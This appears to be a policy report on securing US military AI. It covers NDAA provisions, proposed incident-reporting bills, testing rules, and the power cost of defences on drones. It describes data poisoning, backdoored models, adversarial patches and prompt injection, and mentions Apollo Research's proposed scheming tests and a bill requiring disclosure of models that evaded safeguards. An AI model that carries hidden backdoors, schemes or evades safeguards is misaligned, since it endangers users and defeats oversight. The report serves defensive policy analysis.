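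The requirements could apply to many companies, because they cover anyone who develops, deploys, stores or hosts an AI system for the DoD under a contract or other agreement. They extend to the weights, source code, training data, training methods and evaluation software. But a labelling firm that works for a contractor has no agreement with the DoD, so the new contract terms would have to make contractors pass the requirements on to it.

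Congress wants the strictest requirements, similar to those for national security systems, to apply to the most capable AI systems that hackers are most likely to target. That seems right for a large language model whose weights are worth stealing. A drone's detector is far less capable, but the enemy is much more likely to capture it. Congress also asked for security proportional to the harm that theft or tampering would do, which gives the DoD a reason to set strict requirements for some small models too.

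The secretary has to weigh these benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI development. Congress didn't say how much delay is acceptable, so officials can cite the same section to argue for fielding systems quickly or for securing them.

*CMMC for AI?* (2026), a client alert from the American law firm Crowell & Moring, points out that section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework or the contract requirements. Congress asked only for a progress update by 16 June 2026. The firm also warns that CMMC itself took years. Congress ordered it in December 2019, in the fiscal 2020 act, and the DoD finished the rules in the autumn of 2025. If the AI requirements take as long, they will reach contracts in late 2031.

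Apollo Research, which tests advanced models for deceptive behaviour, is more hopeful. In *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025), it argues that sections 1512 and 1513 could prepare the DoD for outsiders or insiders who poison training data or deliberately build a model that works against its users. Both sections give officials the authority to act against this, but current methods often miss backdoors planted in these ways, so a framework could require a check that nobody yet knows how to do well.

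Some other provisions of the act are more specific, according to the Congressional Research Service. Section 1532 bans the DoD from using or acquiring AI from DeepSeek and from certain countries, including China and Russia, with waivers for purposes such as research and counterterrorism. An official can easily apply the ban to a product with DeepSeek's name on it, but would need a manifest to recognise a renamed model fine-tuned from DeepSeek's. Under section 1507, the secretary must give Congress a certification before eliminating certain cyber red teams that support operational testing. Section 6601 requires the head of the NSA to write guidance on protecting AI from theft or sabotage by other states.

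### Who has to report an attack?

A standard DFARS clause already requires contractors to report, within 72 hours, a cyber incident that affects sensitive defence information or the network that holds it. The clause defines an incident as something done through computer networks, so it would cover an intruder who altered a training set on such a network, but not an opponent who staged scenes for a drone's camera or laid a printed pattern on a roof.

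Members of Congress have proposed three broader schemes. The widest is in a May 2026 draft of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, which would create a central DoD programme for AI incidents and vulnerabilities. An incident would include any event in which an AI system caused unintended harm, went outside its approved limits, performed much worse than it should in realistic conditions, or came close to causing serious harm.

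This definition doesn't require proof of an attack, which is an advantage because units often can't tell an attack from an ordinary error. An official who received twenty reports of missed trucks from different units could look for a common cause that no single unit could see.

The draft calls for "prompt" reporting but sets no limit in hours or days. The official in charge would sort reports by whether they needed a response locally, from one programme or from the whole department. For the most serious group, the DoD would have to write a plan to correct the fault and confirm that the correction was in place before it kept using the system. People who reported in good faith, including subcontractors' staff, would be protected from retaliation. Each year from 2027 to 2031, Congress would get an unclassified report on the number of incidents and the main trends.

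Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a stricter scheme in June 2026, in the US Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026). The bill would apply to companies that supply "frontier" models, which the defence secretary would designate from among general-purpose and other large-scale models. These companies would have 72 hours to report stolen weights, approaches by foreign agents, supply chain compromises and poisoned data, and seven days to report a serious vulnerability, a backdoor or worrying behaviour by the model.

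A report would have to describe the incident, the suspected method, the parts of the system that the attacker reached and the possible effect on military missions. The secretary would pass it to at least six recipients, including the CDAO, the NSA's AI security centre and US Cyber Command, and would notify Congress within a week. A company that discovered poisoned training data would have 72 hours to report it, but one that found a backdoor of unknown origin in a finished model would have seven days. The backdoor would get the longer deadline even though customers are already using the model and may be in more immediate danger.

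In October 2026 Gillibrand and Senator Jim Banks proposed the narrower Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. Vincent reports that it would apply to companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more with the DoD, subject to some further conditions. They would have to disclose their security practices, who has access to the weights, and past cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or acted without instructions. They would also have to certify at least every 90 days that this information was still accurate. As in the June bill, companies would have 72 hours to report incidents such as stolen weights and seven days to report vulnerabilities and worrying behaviour, but the seven days would begin only when the company discovers that the problem is material.

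The $100 million threshold would leave out most suppliers of small military models. The three known SABER contracts together fall far short of it. Some large AI companies might not meet it either. In 2025 the DoD signed contracts worth "up to" $200 million each with four of them, so the answer could depend on whether the threshold counts a contract's maximum value or the money spent.

The table below applies the existing clause and the three proposals to invented cases. In the second and third cases, a company has sold the DoD a drone detector for $20 million.

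| Event | Existing DFARS clause | House draft | Gillibrand's June bill | Banks-Gillibrand bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackers copy the weights of a chatbot that the DoD rents for $150 million | Only if they reach sensitive defence information or the network that holds it | Unclear, since the draft defines incidents by what the AI system does | Yes, within 72 hours | Yes, within 72 hours |
| A labelling firm poisons the detector's training data | Probably not | Yes, promptly | No, the detector isn't a frontier model | No, the contract is too small |
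| A roof patch hides trucks from the detector | No | Yes, if someone notices | No | No |

The Senate bills deal best with theft from large companies, while the House draft is much better suited to failures in the field. Congress could pass both kinds with little duplication.

### Where the bills stood in December 2026

None of the proposals had become law by early December. MeriTalk reported that the House passed its defence bill on 22 July with an AI incident and vulnerability programme in it. On 14 July, the Senate had failed to start debate on its own version because Democrats objected to military action against Iran and to the bill's overall spending.

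Democrats then won both chambers in the November elections, and the outgoing Congress returned with only a few weeks left. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the bill's future uncertain, mainly because the parties disagreed about total defence spending. Defense Daily's *Kaine* reported that Senator Tim Kaine expected Congress to settle the policy and spending bills at the same time. By 2 December, negotiators were in the final stage of talks, and party leaders were reportedly considering attaching the defence bill to a government funding bill, according to Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*.

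Gillibrand's June bill went to the Senate Armed Services Committee. It would also restrict autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, which makes it much harder to pass than a reporting rule alone. The Banks-Gillibrand proposal may have a better chance as part of the defence bill. In Fox's *Sen Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*, Banks described bipartisan language in that bill requiring AI contractors to report potential insider threats. Any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse.

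Some members of the House preferred guidance to a legal duty. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Ronny Jackson offered in June, would have the DoD advise AI contractors on vetting staff, controlling access and watching for spies. It states that contractors don't have to follow this advice.

### Voluntary channels

Companies can already share information about attacks voluntarily. MITRE, which runs the ATLAS catalogue of attacks, started an AI incident-sharing scheme in October 2024. Members submit incidents, and MITRE removes identifying details before passing them on. In January 2025 CISA published a playbook that explains what to tell it about an AI incident or vulnerability and how the agency will handle the information. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed an information-sharing centre for AI under the Department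 of Homeland Security. Banerjee and Aarne were still asking for such a centre in 2026.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much companies use these channels, since the reports are confidential. Companies have good reasons to hold back, because a report could lose a supplier its next contract, help a competitor or provide evidence for a lawsuit. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduced the risk of lawsuits by giving legal protection to companies that shared information about cyber threats. In April 2026 the Congressional Research Service noted that the act had expired on 30 January and that Congress was considering whether to renew it. Without that protection, company lawyers have a stronger reason to advise against sharing.

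An executive order of June 2026 created an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse". According to Military Times, AI companies can volunteer to have the DoD scan their systems for software vulnerabilities before release. Emil Michael, the DoD's chief technology officer, said companies whose models could serve as cyber weapons might give the government 30 days to examine them. The government could use that time to find weaknesses in systems such as electricity grids and hospitals before hackers can exploit them with the models' help.

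The clearinghouse therefore seems to be mainly a way to protect other people's software from powerful models. It may also find faults in the models themselves, but it is a poor substitute for incident reports because it examines a system before anyone has used it in the field. Michael said he thought OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all agreed that the idea was good. His statement is weaker evidence than a count of the models companies have submitted.

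### Do the rules require tests?

Most official documents on AI security do more to name risks than to prescribe tests. With a prescribed test, a programme knows what to do as well as what to worry about. For example, it might have to attack a vehicle detector with adversarial patches before fielding and report how many vehicles the detector missed.

The strongest American requirement applies to weapons. DoD Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, requires testing to show that a weapon works as intended in realistic conditions against an opponent who adapts and uses countermeasures. A patch designed to fool the weapon's targeting model would be one such countermeasure. But the directive doesn't list the attacks to try, and it doesn't cover a detector that only helps analysts sort pictures. The House's fiscal 2027 draft would extend the DoD's rules to AI systems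 that materially influence decisions about the use of force and require rapid retesting of those systems.

Gillibrand's June bill goes further for uses it calls high-consequence, such as support for lethal targeting. A senior official would have to confirm in writing that the DoD had tested the system in realistic conditions, "including adversarial conditions where feasible". The words "where feasible" could weaken the requirement considerably, since a programme without a skilled red team could argue that testing against a serious attack wasn't feasible.

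For other systems, the DoD published a guide in 2025 on tailoring its ordinary cybersecurity risk management to AI. It helps programmes choose safeguards and check whether they are in place. NIST is developing similar guidance, called overlays, for a wider audience. Each overlay takes security controls, such as limiting who can change a file, from the hundreds in NIST's existing catalogue and adapts them to one type of system. In August 2025 NIST proposed overlays for five situations, including using a single AI agent, using several agents, and fine-tuning predictive models.

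The DoD could make a NIST overlay a contract requirement for defence contractors, even though NIST can't impose one itself, because Section 1513 directs the DoD to draw on the NIST series that includes the control catalogue.

In Britain, the defence ministry's JSP 936 directive, published in November 2024, is binding within the ministry. It requires teams to verify and validate their AI systems and to manage security risks, but largely leaves the methods to them. The government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, published in January 2025, is voluntary and applies to AI in general. It calls on developers to run security tests before releasing a system, preferably with independent testers, and to check that a model's answers don't let users reconstruct confidential information.

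NATO's members adopted an AI strategy in 2021 and revised it in 2024. Under its reliability principle, members promise to test the safety, security and robustness of AI systems throughout their life. This commitment is mainly political, because NATO cannot stop a member from fielding a system that hasn't passed such tests.

| Document | Status | What it asks for on testing |
|---|---|---|
| DoD Directive 3000.09 | Binding in the DoD, for weapons | Realistic tests against an adaptive opponent |
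| Section 1512 | Binding on the DoD | Testing standards, which the DoD has to write |
| Section 1513 | Binding on contractors once it is in their contracts | Continuous monitoring, but no particular attack tests |
| DoD risk management guide | Guidance | Checks that safeguards are in place |
| NIST overlays | In development, voluntary on their own | Controls for each type of system |
| JSP 936 | Binding in the British defence ministry | Verification and validation, with methods left to the team |
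| UK code of practice | Voluntary | Security tests before release |
| NATO strategy | Political commitment | Testing throughout a system's life |

None of these documents sets a minimum score for all models, and there is a good argument for not setting one. If a rule required 80% accuracy against one standard attack, developers would tune their models to that attack, and the score would soon show little beyond resistance to it. The right score also depends on the task, because a missed truck matters more to a unit under fire than to an analyst compiling a monthly count.

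Without a threshold, a programme can run a test, get a bad result and field the system anyway. Apollo Research has suggested a reasonable compromise for the related problem of scheming. It wants the DoD to test advanced models for it and compare the results with acceptable failure rates that each programme has already written into its test plan. Programmes could do the same for adversarial patches and planted instructions. The law would then require a threshold without fixing the number, and officials couldn't relax it after seeing the results.

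### The argument over compulsory reporting

Banks argues that reporting would give the DoD "the visibility it needs to stop insider threats". The case for reporting is strongest where agencies share models or buy from the same suppliers, since one attack or backdoor can then affect them all. A supplier that doesn't report a problem avoids embarrassment while the model's other users bear most of the risk, and voluntary schemes do little to change that.

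Reports would also give programmes better evidence for choosing their defences, which they now have to do largely by judgement. Even a rough annual count of poisoned datasets and stolen weights would help.

Companies can object that frequent reporting is expensive. If each 90-day certification took 500 hours of staff time at $200 an hour, four a year would cost $400,000, which is 0.4% of a contract worth $100 million a year but 20% of one worth $2 million. This is a fair reason to exempt small suppliers from regular certification, but a much weaker reason to excuse them from reporting attacks, which should be rare.

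Secrecy is a more serious difficulty, because a useful report may contain trade secrets or classified details, and a central collection of reports would be worth stealing. Sending each report to six or more offices, as the June bill proposes, makes it easier to warn the right people but creates more places where it could leak. Both the June bill and the House draft require procedures to protect this information but leave the DoD to design them.

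An opponent could also use a published report as a guide. In ordinary software, researchers often delay publication until the maker has released a fix. Fully fixing a model may take months of collecting data and retraining, and the attack may also work on other models whose owners don't know about it yet. These are strong reasons not to publish the details of an attack that still works, but they apply much less to confidential reporting to the DoD. The House's annual report would contain totals and trends, which would be of little help to an attacker.

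A legal deadline for reporting problems can also discourage companies from looking for them. The deadline runs from the moment of discovery, so a company that never scans its models has nothing to report. When backdoors are rare, a company that does scan will get mostly false alarms. If every alarm counted as a discovery, the company would have to report many false alarms, and officials might stop reading the reports closely.

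Banks and Gillibrand propose starting the seven days only when the company knows that a problem is material. This would give the company time to check an alarm first, but it would also let the company postpone the deadline by putting off deciding whether it is. The House draft's protection for people who report in good faith would help, because an engineer who thought the company was stalling could go to the DoD directly.

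Compulsory reporting would help least with evasion in the field, because soldiers can't report an adversarial patch on a truck they never detected. Contractors can find intruders in their logs and bad labellers in their records, so most reports would be about theft and poisoning. Very few would mention patches, however often opponents used them.

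## How do programmes decide which defences to field?

In November 2020, Nand Mulchandani of the JAIC told FedScoop that the trick to fielding AI was to work out "what tech/products are ready to deploy and in what 'domain'". He was talking about AI products in general, but programmes can ask the same question about a defence. A method that is ready for a data centre may be useless on a drone, and some systems will never face the attack it stops.

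The JAIC's products at the time included tools for predicting repairs, for cybersecurity and for troops' health. A repair model takes its inputs from the army's own engines. An opponent would struggle to alter those inputs, so the programme should probably start by protecting the stored data. A model that looks for malware has to read files that attackers wrote, so it needs protection against evasion from the start.

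### From research to use

A new defence typically goes through these stages:

1. Researchers test it on standard datasets, then on data and hardware closer to those in the field. The DoD grades maturity from 1 (basic principles) to 9 (proven in real missions).
2. A receiving office takes it over from the researchers and adapts it for military users.
3. A programme builds it into a system and tests the system again.
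4. A senior official grants an authority to operate, which formally accepts the remaining security risk of running the system on a DoD network.
5. Engineers maintain the defence as the model, the surrounding software and the attacks change.

A defence can get stuck between the researchers and the people who would use it. The House Armed Services Committee says that gaps between the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the DoD, and the armed services delay the move into service programmes. Money can also run out along the way, because research, purchasing and maintenance have separate budgets. The committee's draft defence bill for fiscal 2027 would let programmes use any of the three budgets at any point in a piece of software's life. This could help defences in particular, because an army has to retrain a robust detector whenever it adds a new type of vehicle,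 and that work could count as either research or maintenance.

The authority to operate can discourage improvements. An official grants it for a particular version of a system, and adversarial training changes every weight in the model. If the retrained version needs a new assessment, the programme manager has a reason to keep the old model.

### What GARD and TrojAI handed over

DARPA's GARD programme is the best-documented case of a handover. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* reports that Matt Turek, deputy director of DARPA's Information Innovation Office, said in 2024 that GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses" and that the CDAO had received some of its tools and capabilities. He called the CDAO a natural partner because it could spread the tools across the DoD. The DoD had requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and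 nothing for 2025, so another organisation had to take over the tools.

Turek didn't list what the CDAO received, but one item was Armory, GARD's testbed. Its developer, Two Six Technologies, wrote *Armory open-source strategy* for the managers of JATIC, the CDAO's testing programme. The document explains that the JATIC version began in 2023 as a direct copy of GARD's and then diverged radically. The company kept it on a closed server at first because the CDAO hadn't decided how to handle open-source software. It then planned to publish the new version as the next release of Armory.

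The handover mostly meant that the same company kept working on the same software for a new customer. Armory's page credits both a DARPA contract and an Army contract for JATIC. The company will maintain the software for as long as the Army contract lasts, and it promised JATIC's other contractors at least one release a quarter. The arrangement also offers some protection against sabotage, because outsiders can suggest changes to the code but only the company's staff can accept them. Whoever approves a change is as responsible for it as if they had written it.

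HEART, the DoD version of IBM's toolbox, also has roots in GARD. JATIC's *Introduction to HEART* describes it as a curated subset of the original, with an interface for people who write little code. DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception* lists benchmark data and training materials among the programme's other products.

Armory and HEART measure how well a model withstands attack. Testers might learn from them that a patch hides 40% of trucks, but the programme would still have to find a defence that works. Neither Turek nor the tools' developers named a fielded system that uses a defence from GARD. Some systems may well use one, but a programme has good reason not to disclose how it protects a targeting model. The public evidence supports only the claim that GARD gave the DoD better ways to test models.

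Tests are also easier for programmes to adopt than defences. Testers can run Armory on a copy of any model, so the drone loses no accuracy or battery power and the approving official has no change to review. With a defence, each programme has to fit it to its own system.

There is less evidence that agencies have adopted defences from IARPA's TrojAI programme. In a chapter on its commercial and government impact, Reese and colleagues warn that hidden backdoors could cause power cuts and battlefield deaths, but they don't name an agency that uses the programme's detectors or an office that has taken them over. They write that TrojAI seems to be ending too soon, though other DARPA and IARPA programmes are looking to continue the work.

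Any office that took over the detectors would have a lot of maintenance to do. Many detectors are sensitive to training choices, such as the learning rate, that the buyer of a suspect model may not know. Combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining detectors from one team, so the office would ideally maintain detectors from more than one team.

A perfect contest score doesn't prove that a detector is ready. In the April 2024 language model round, four teams' detectors had perfect scores on models whose triggers worked more than 95% of the time. When the testers tried these detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, the results varied widely, and the worst were close to guessing. The same kind of change had made little difference in an earlier question-answering round. Less reliable triggers still matter because an opponent who can use a trigger many times may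 be satisfied if it works only half the time.

### What each defence demands of a system

Suppose a drone's camera delivers 30 frames a second and an undefended detector runs once per frame. Randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over many noisy copies of each image, needs 30,000 runs a second with 1,000 copies per frame. Masking each frame in 36 places, one at a time, to defeat a patch takes at least 1,080 runs a second, and more when the results differ. Checking the signature on the model file takes no detector runs. Software reads the file once, at start-up, and a processor that can hash 500 megabytes a second would hash a 50-megabyte detector in a tenth of a second.

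On a small drone, these differences can settle the choice. If each run uses 0.1 joules, the undefended detector draws 3 watts, masking draws 108 watts and smoothing draws 3,000 watts. Smoothing would empty a 100-watt-hour battery in two minutes, even with the motors off. More efficient chips would lower all three figures but not change their ratios.

A programme can save power by using a computationally heavy defence on only some frames. Masking one frame a second takes 36 extra detector runs each second, which roughly doubles the detector's work. The programme should choose these frames on a schedule instead of waiting for odd output, because when a patch hides a truck, the detector outputs nothing that could trigger the defence.

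The same defence can be practical in an office. An agency that checks 10,000 uploaded identity photographs a day would need 10 million runs a day for smoothing, or about 116 a second, which one good graphics processor can probably handle. Smoothing also fits the threat better, since an applicant can edit the image file directly and doesn't need a pattern that still works when photographed. It would still guarantee protection only against very faint changes, and it wouldn't stop a fraudster from sending a picture of someone else's face.

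The table compares the main defences. Where it gives runs per second, it assumes the same 30 frames a second.

| Defence | Cost on the running system | Attack covered | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed model file | One check at start-up | Changes to the file after signing | Strong |
| Adversarial training | No extra runs, but some lost accuracy | Small changes across the image | Strong on standard pictures, little from the field |
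| Randomised smoothing, 1,000 copies | 30,000 runs a second | Very faint changes | Mathematical proof, but only for tiny changes |
| Masking, 36 masks | At least 1,080 runs a second | One patch, up to a chosen size | Mathematical proof, but for labelling whole images |
| Comparing two sensors | A second sensor and 30 more runs a second | Attacks that fool only one sensor | Mixed, since researchers have fooled two at once |
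| Voting by 1,001 models | 30,030 runs a second | A limited number of poisoned examples | Mathematical proof, but weak protection on harder tasks |
| Backdoor scan | None, after minutes to days of scanning beforehand | Backdoors similar to known ones | Good in contests, uncertain elsewhere |
| Fewer permissions for an agent | Little computing, but more work for staff | Harmful actions after prompt injection | Sound in principle, with few measurements |
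| Limits on queries | Little computing, but some inconvenience | Copying a model through its answers | Mixed, since attackers can use many accounts |

The cheap defences with strong evidence that they work mostly stop people who tamper with files or misuse an agent. To counter printed patches, a drone programme has to choose between masking, which takes a lot of power, and methods that use less power but have weaker evidence. The programme should probably sign the weights and scan any model it buys, then train the detector on images with patches, and add a second sensor if the aircraft can carry one. For an office assistant that reads outside documents, limiting its permissions should come first.

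A defence can take little computation to run and still not be ready to field. A linear probe, for example, monitors a language model by multiplying the model's internal signals by a fixed set of numbers and adding up the results. This takes a few thousand multiplications, while the model itself needs billions for each token. TrojAI's testers tried probes on 40 models, and at the best layer of each model the probes distinguished active backdoors from normal behaviour with an average AUC of 0.935. But the testers trained every probe on examples of the trigger, which a programme wouldn't have unless it had already found the backdoor. The monitor described in *Compositional Threat Analysis* worked without such examples, so this obstacle may not last.

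Defences for captured hardware also seem unfinished. The House committee directed the Army to report by 1 December 2026 on its anti-tamper technology, including the most important shortfalls and a schedule for funding further research.

### Speed or assurance

Testing and approving a defence takes time, and the DoD's leaders have decided to put speed first. On 9 January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the DoD now also calls itself, issued an AI strategy signed by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* quotes its central claims, that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The strategy applies the same reasoning to security approvals and testing, although "alignment" usually means how closely a system's behaviour matches what people intend and doesn't refer specifically to attacks.

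A new Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that slows AI delivery, unless a statute imposes it, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that Hegseth said the DoD now treats barriers to data sharing, authority to operate and testing as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". The DoD's AI strategy also calls for the department to have the latest commercial models within 30 days of public release, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026).

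The board can't waive sections 1512 and 1513 of the fiscal 2026 defence act, because Congress wrote them. But most detailed testing rules are DoD policy. Even the requirement for realistic tests of autonomous weapons comes from a DoD directive, so in principle the board could waive it.

In June 2026 Emil Michael said that the number of monthly AI users had risen from about 80,000 to 1.5 million in six months. Military Times paraphrased him as describing federal employees, but he probably meant the DoD, since he then predicted that three quarters of the department would be using AI by the end of the year. The DoD's dispute with Anthropic concerns the terms on which the armed forces may use the company's models, not how well the models resist attack.

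Officials will probably also have to approve more ordinary software. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that new guidance on what the DoD calls "Accelerated Mission Software" took effect on 8 September.

Congress has tried to get both speed and assurance. Section 1533 of the fiscal 2026 act calls for a team from across the DoD to assess its AI models. A shared assessment could save programmes from judging the same commercial model separately, though it wouldn't replace tests of the complete system.

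The House committee's draft for fiscal 2027 would add an Artificial Intelligence Model Rapid Deployment Framework, run by the CDAO, with the same 30-day goal. It would cover only centrally managed platforms that serve several parts of the DoD, so it would exclude a detector built for one type of drone. Models would go through a standard security review that includes adversarial tests and supply chain checks. Officials could reuse earlier approval documents, and a registry would record each model's versions and security status.

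The draft, which had not become law by early December, would require the CDAO to measure how long evaluation and approval take and to report to Congress each year on progress towards the 30-day target. The framework includes no similar measure of the weaknesses that testers find. A separate reporting programme in the draft would give Congress a yearly count of reported vulnerabilities, including those found in testing, but a low count could mean either that the models are sound or that the tests were rushed. Officials would therefore have more reason to finish tests on time than to make them thorough.

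Hegseth and Michael have a serious case. Michael argues that the DoD has historically underused AI, according to *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026). Delay can also lead to deaths. If a detector would help a unit spot ambushes, soldiers go without that help during every month of testing, and the attack the testers worry about may never come.

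Hegseth also wants the DoD to "weaponize learning speed", and wide use does reveal faults. Suppose a fault appears once in every 10,000 sessions. A test team that runs 1,000 sessions has about a 10% chance of seeing it. GenAI.mil had 180,000 agent sessions a week in April, and at that rate the fault would appear about 18 times a week.

This argument works for accidental faults but not for a weakness that an opponent is saving for a war. A backdoor will cause no trouble in a year of daily service if nobody uses its trigger, and commanders may trust the system more because of that year.

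Reese and colleagues want a dedicated red team or certification body to test models rigorously before an organisation puts them into critical systems. Their programme's results support this, because nobody can yet be certain of removing a backdoor completely. An army that finds one after fielding a model may have to replace that model everywhere. If 2,000 drones carry it and engineers can update 50 a day, the replacement takes 40 days, and drones on operations may have to wait until the end.

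Senators Banks and Gillibrand also want more oversight, and Vincent describes their bill as covering commercial models that the DoD already uses. Field (2026) writes in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* that the House tends to favour industry and innovation, while the Senate has sometimes been more rigid. Field adds that lawmakers worry that the DoD hasn't used the flexible powers it received in recent years. If they are right, formal rules only partly explain the delay, and waiving tests may save less time than Hegseth expects.

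The case for speed is strongest where a model is easy to withdraw. Administrators of a central platform could switch off a faulty model within hours, although the reports it had already influenced would still circulate. A model on hundreds of drones, or one that helps choose targets, deserves a longer test because recalling it is slow and its mistakes can kill people. The House draft would allow a compromise for systems that influence the use of force by having the DoD write rules for "conditional or temporary operational use", with measures to reduce the risk. For example, one unit could use a new detector for 60 days while analysts checked a sample of the frames by hand.

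Fast approval can also strengthen a defence. Schuyler Moore of US Central Command worried about an army that needs six months to retrain a model after an opponent changes camouflage. If engineers can retrain the model in a week but officials take five months to approve it, approval accounts for most of the time the opponent gains. The Barrier Removal Board could greatly improve security by giving priority to repairs to approved systems.
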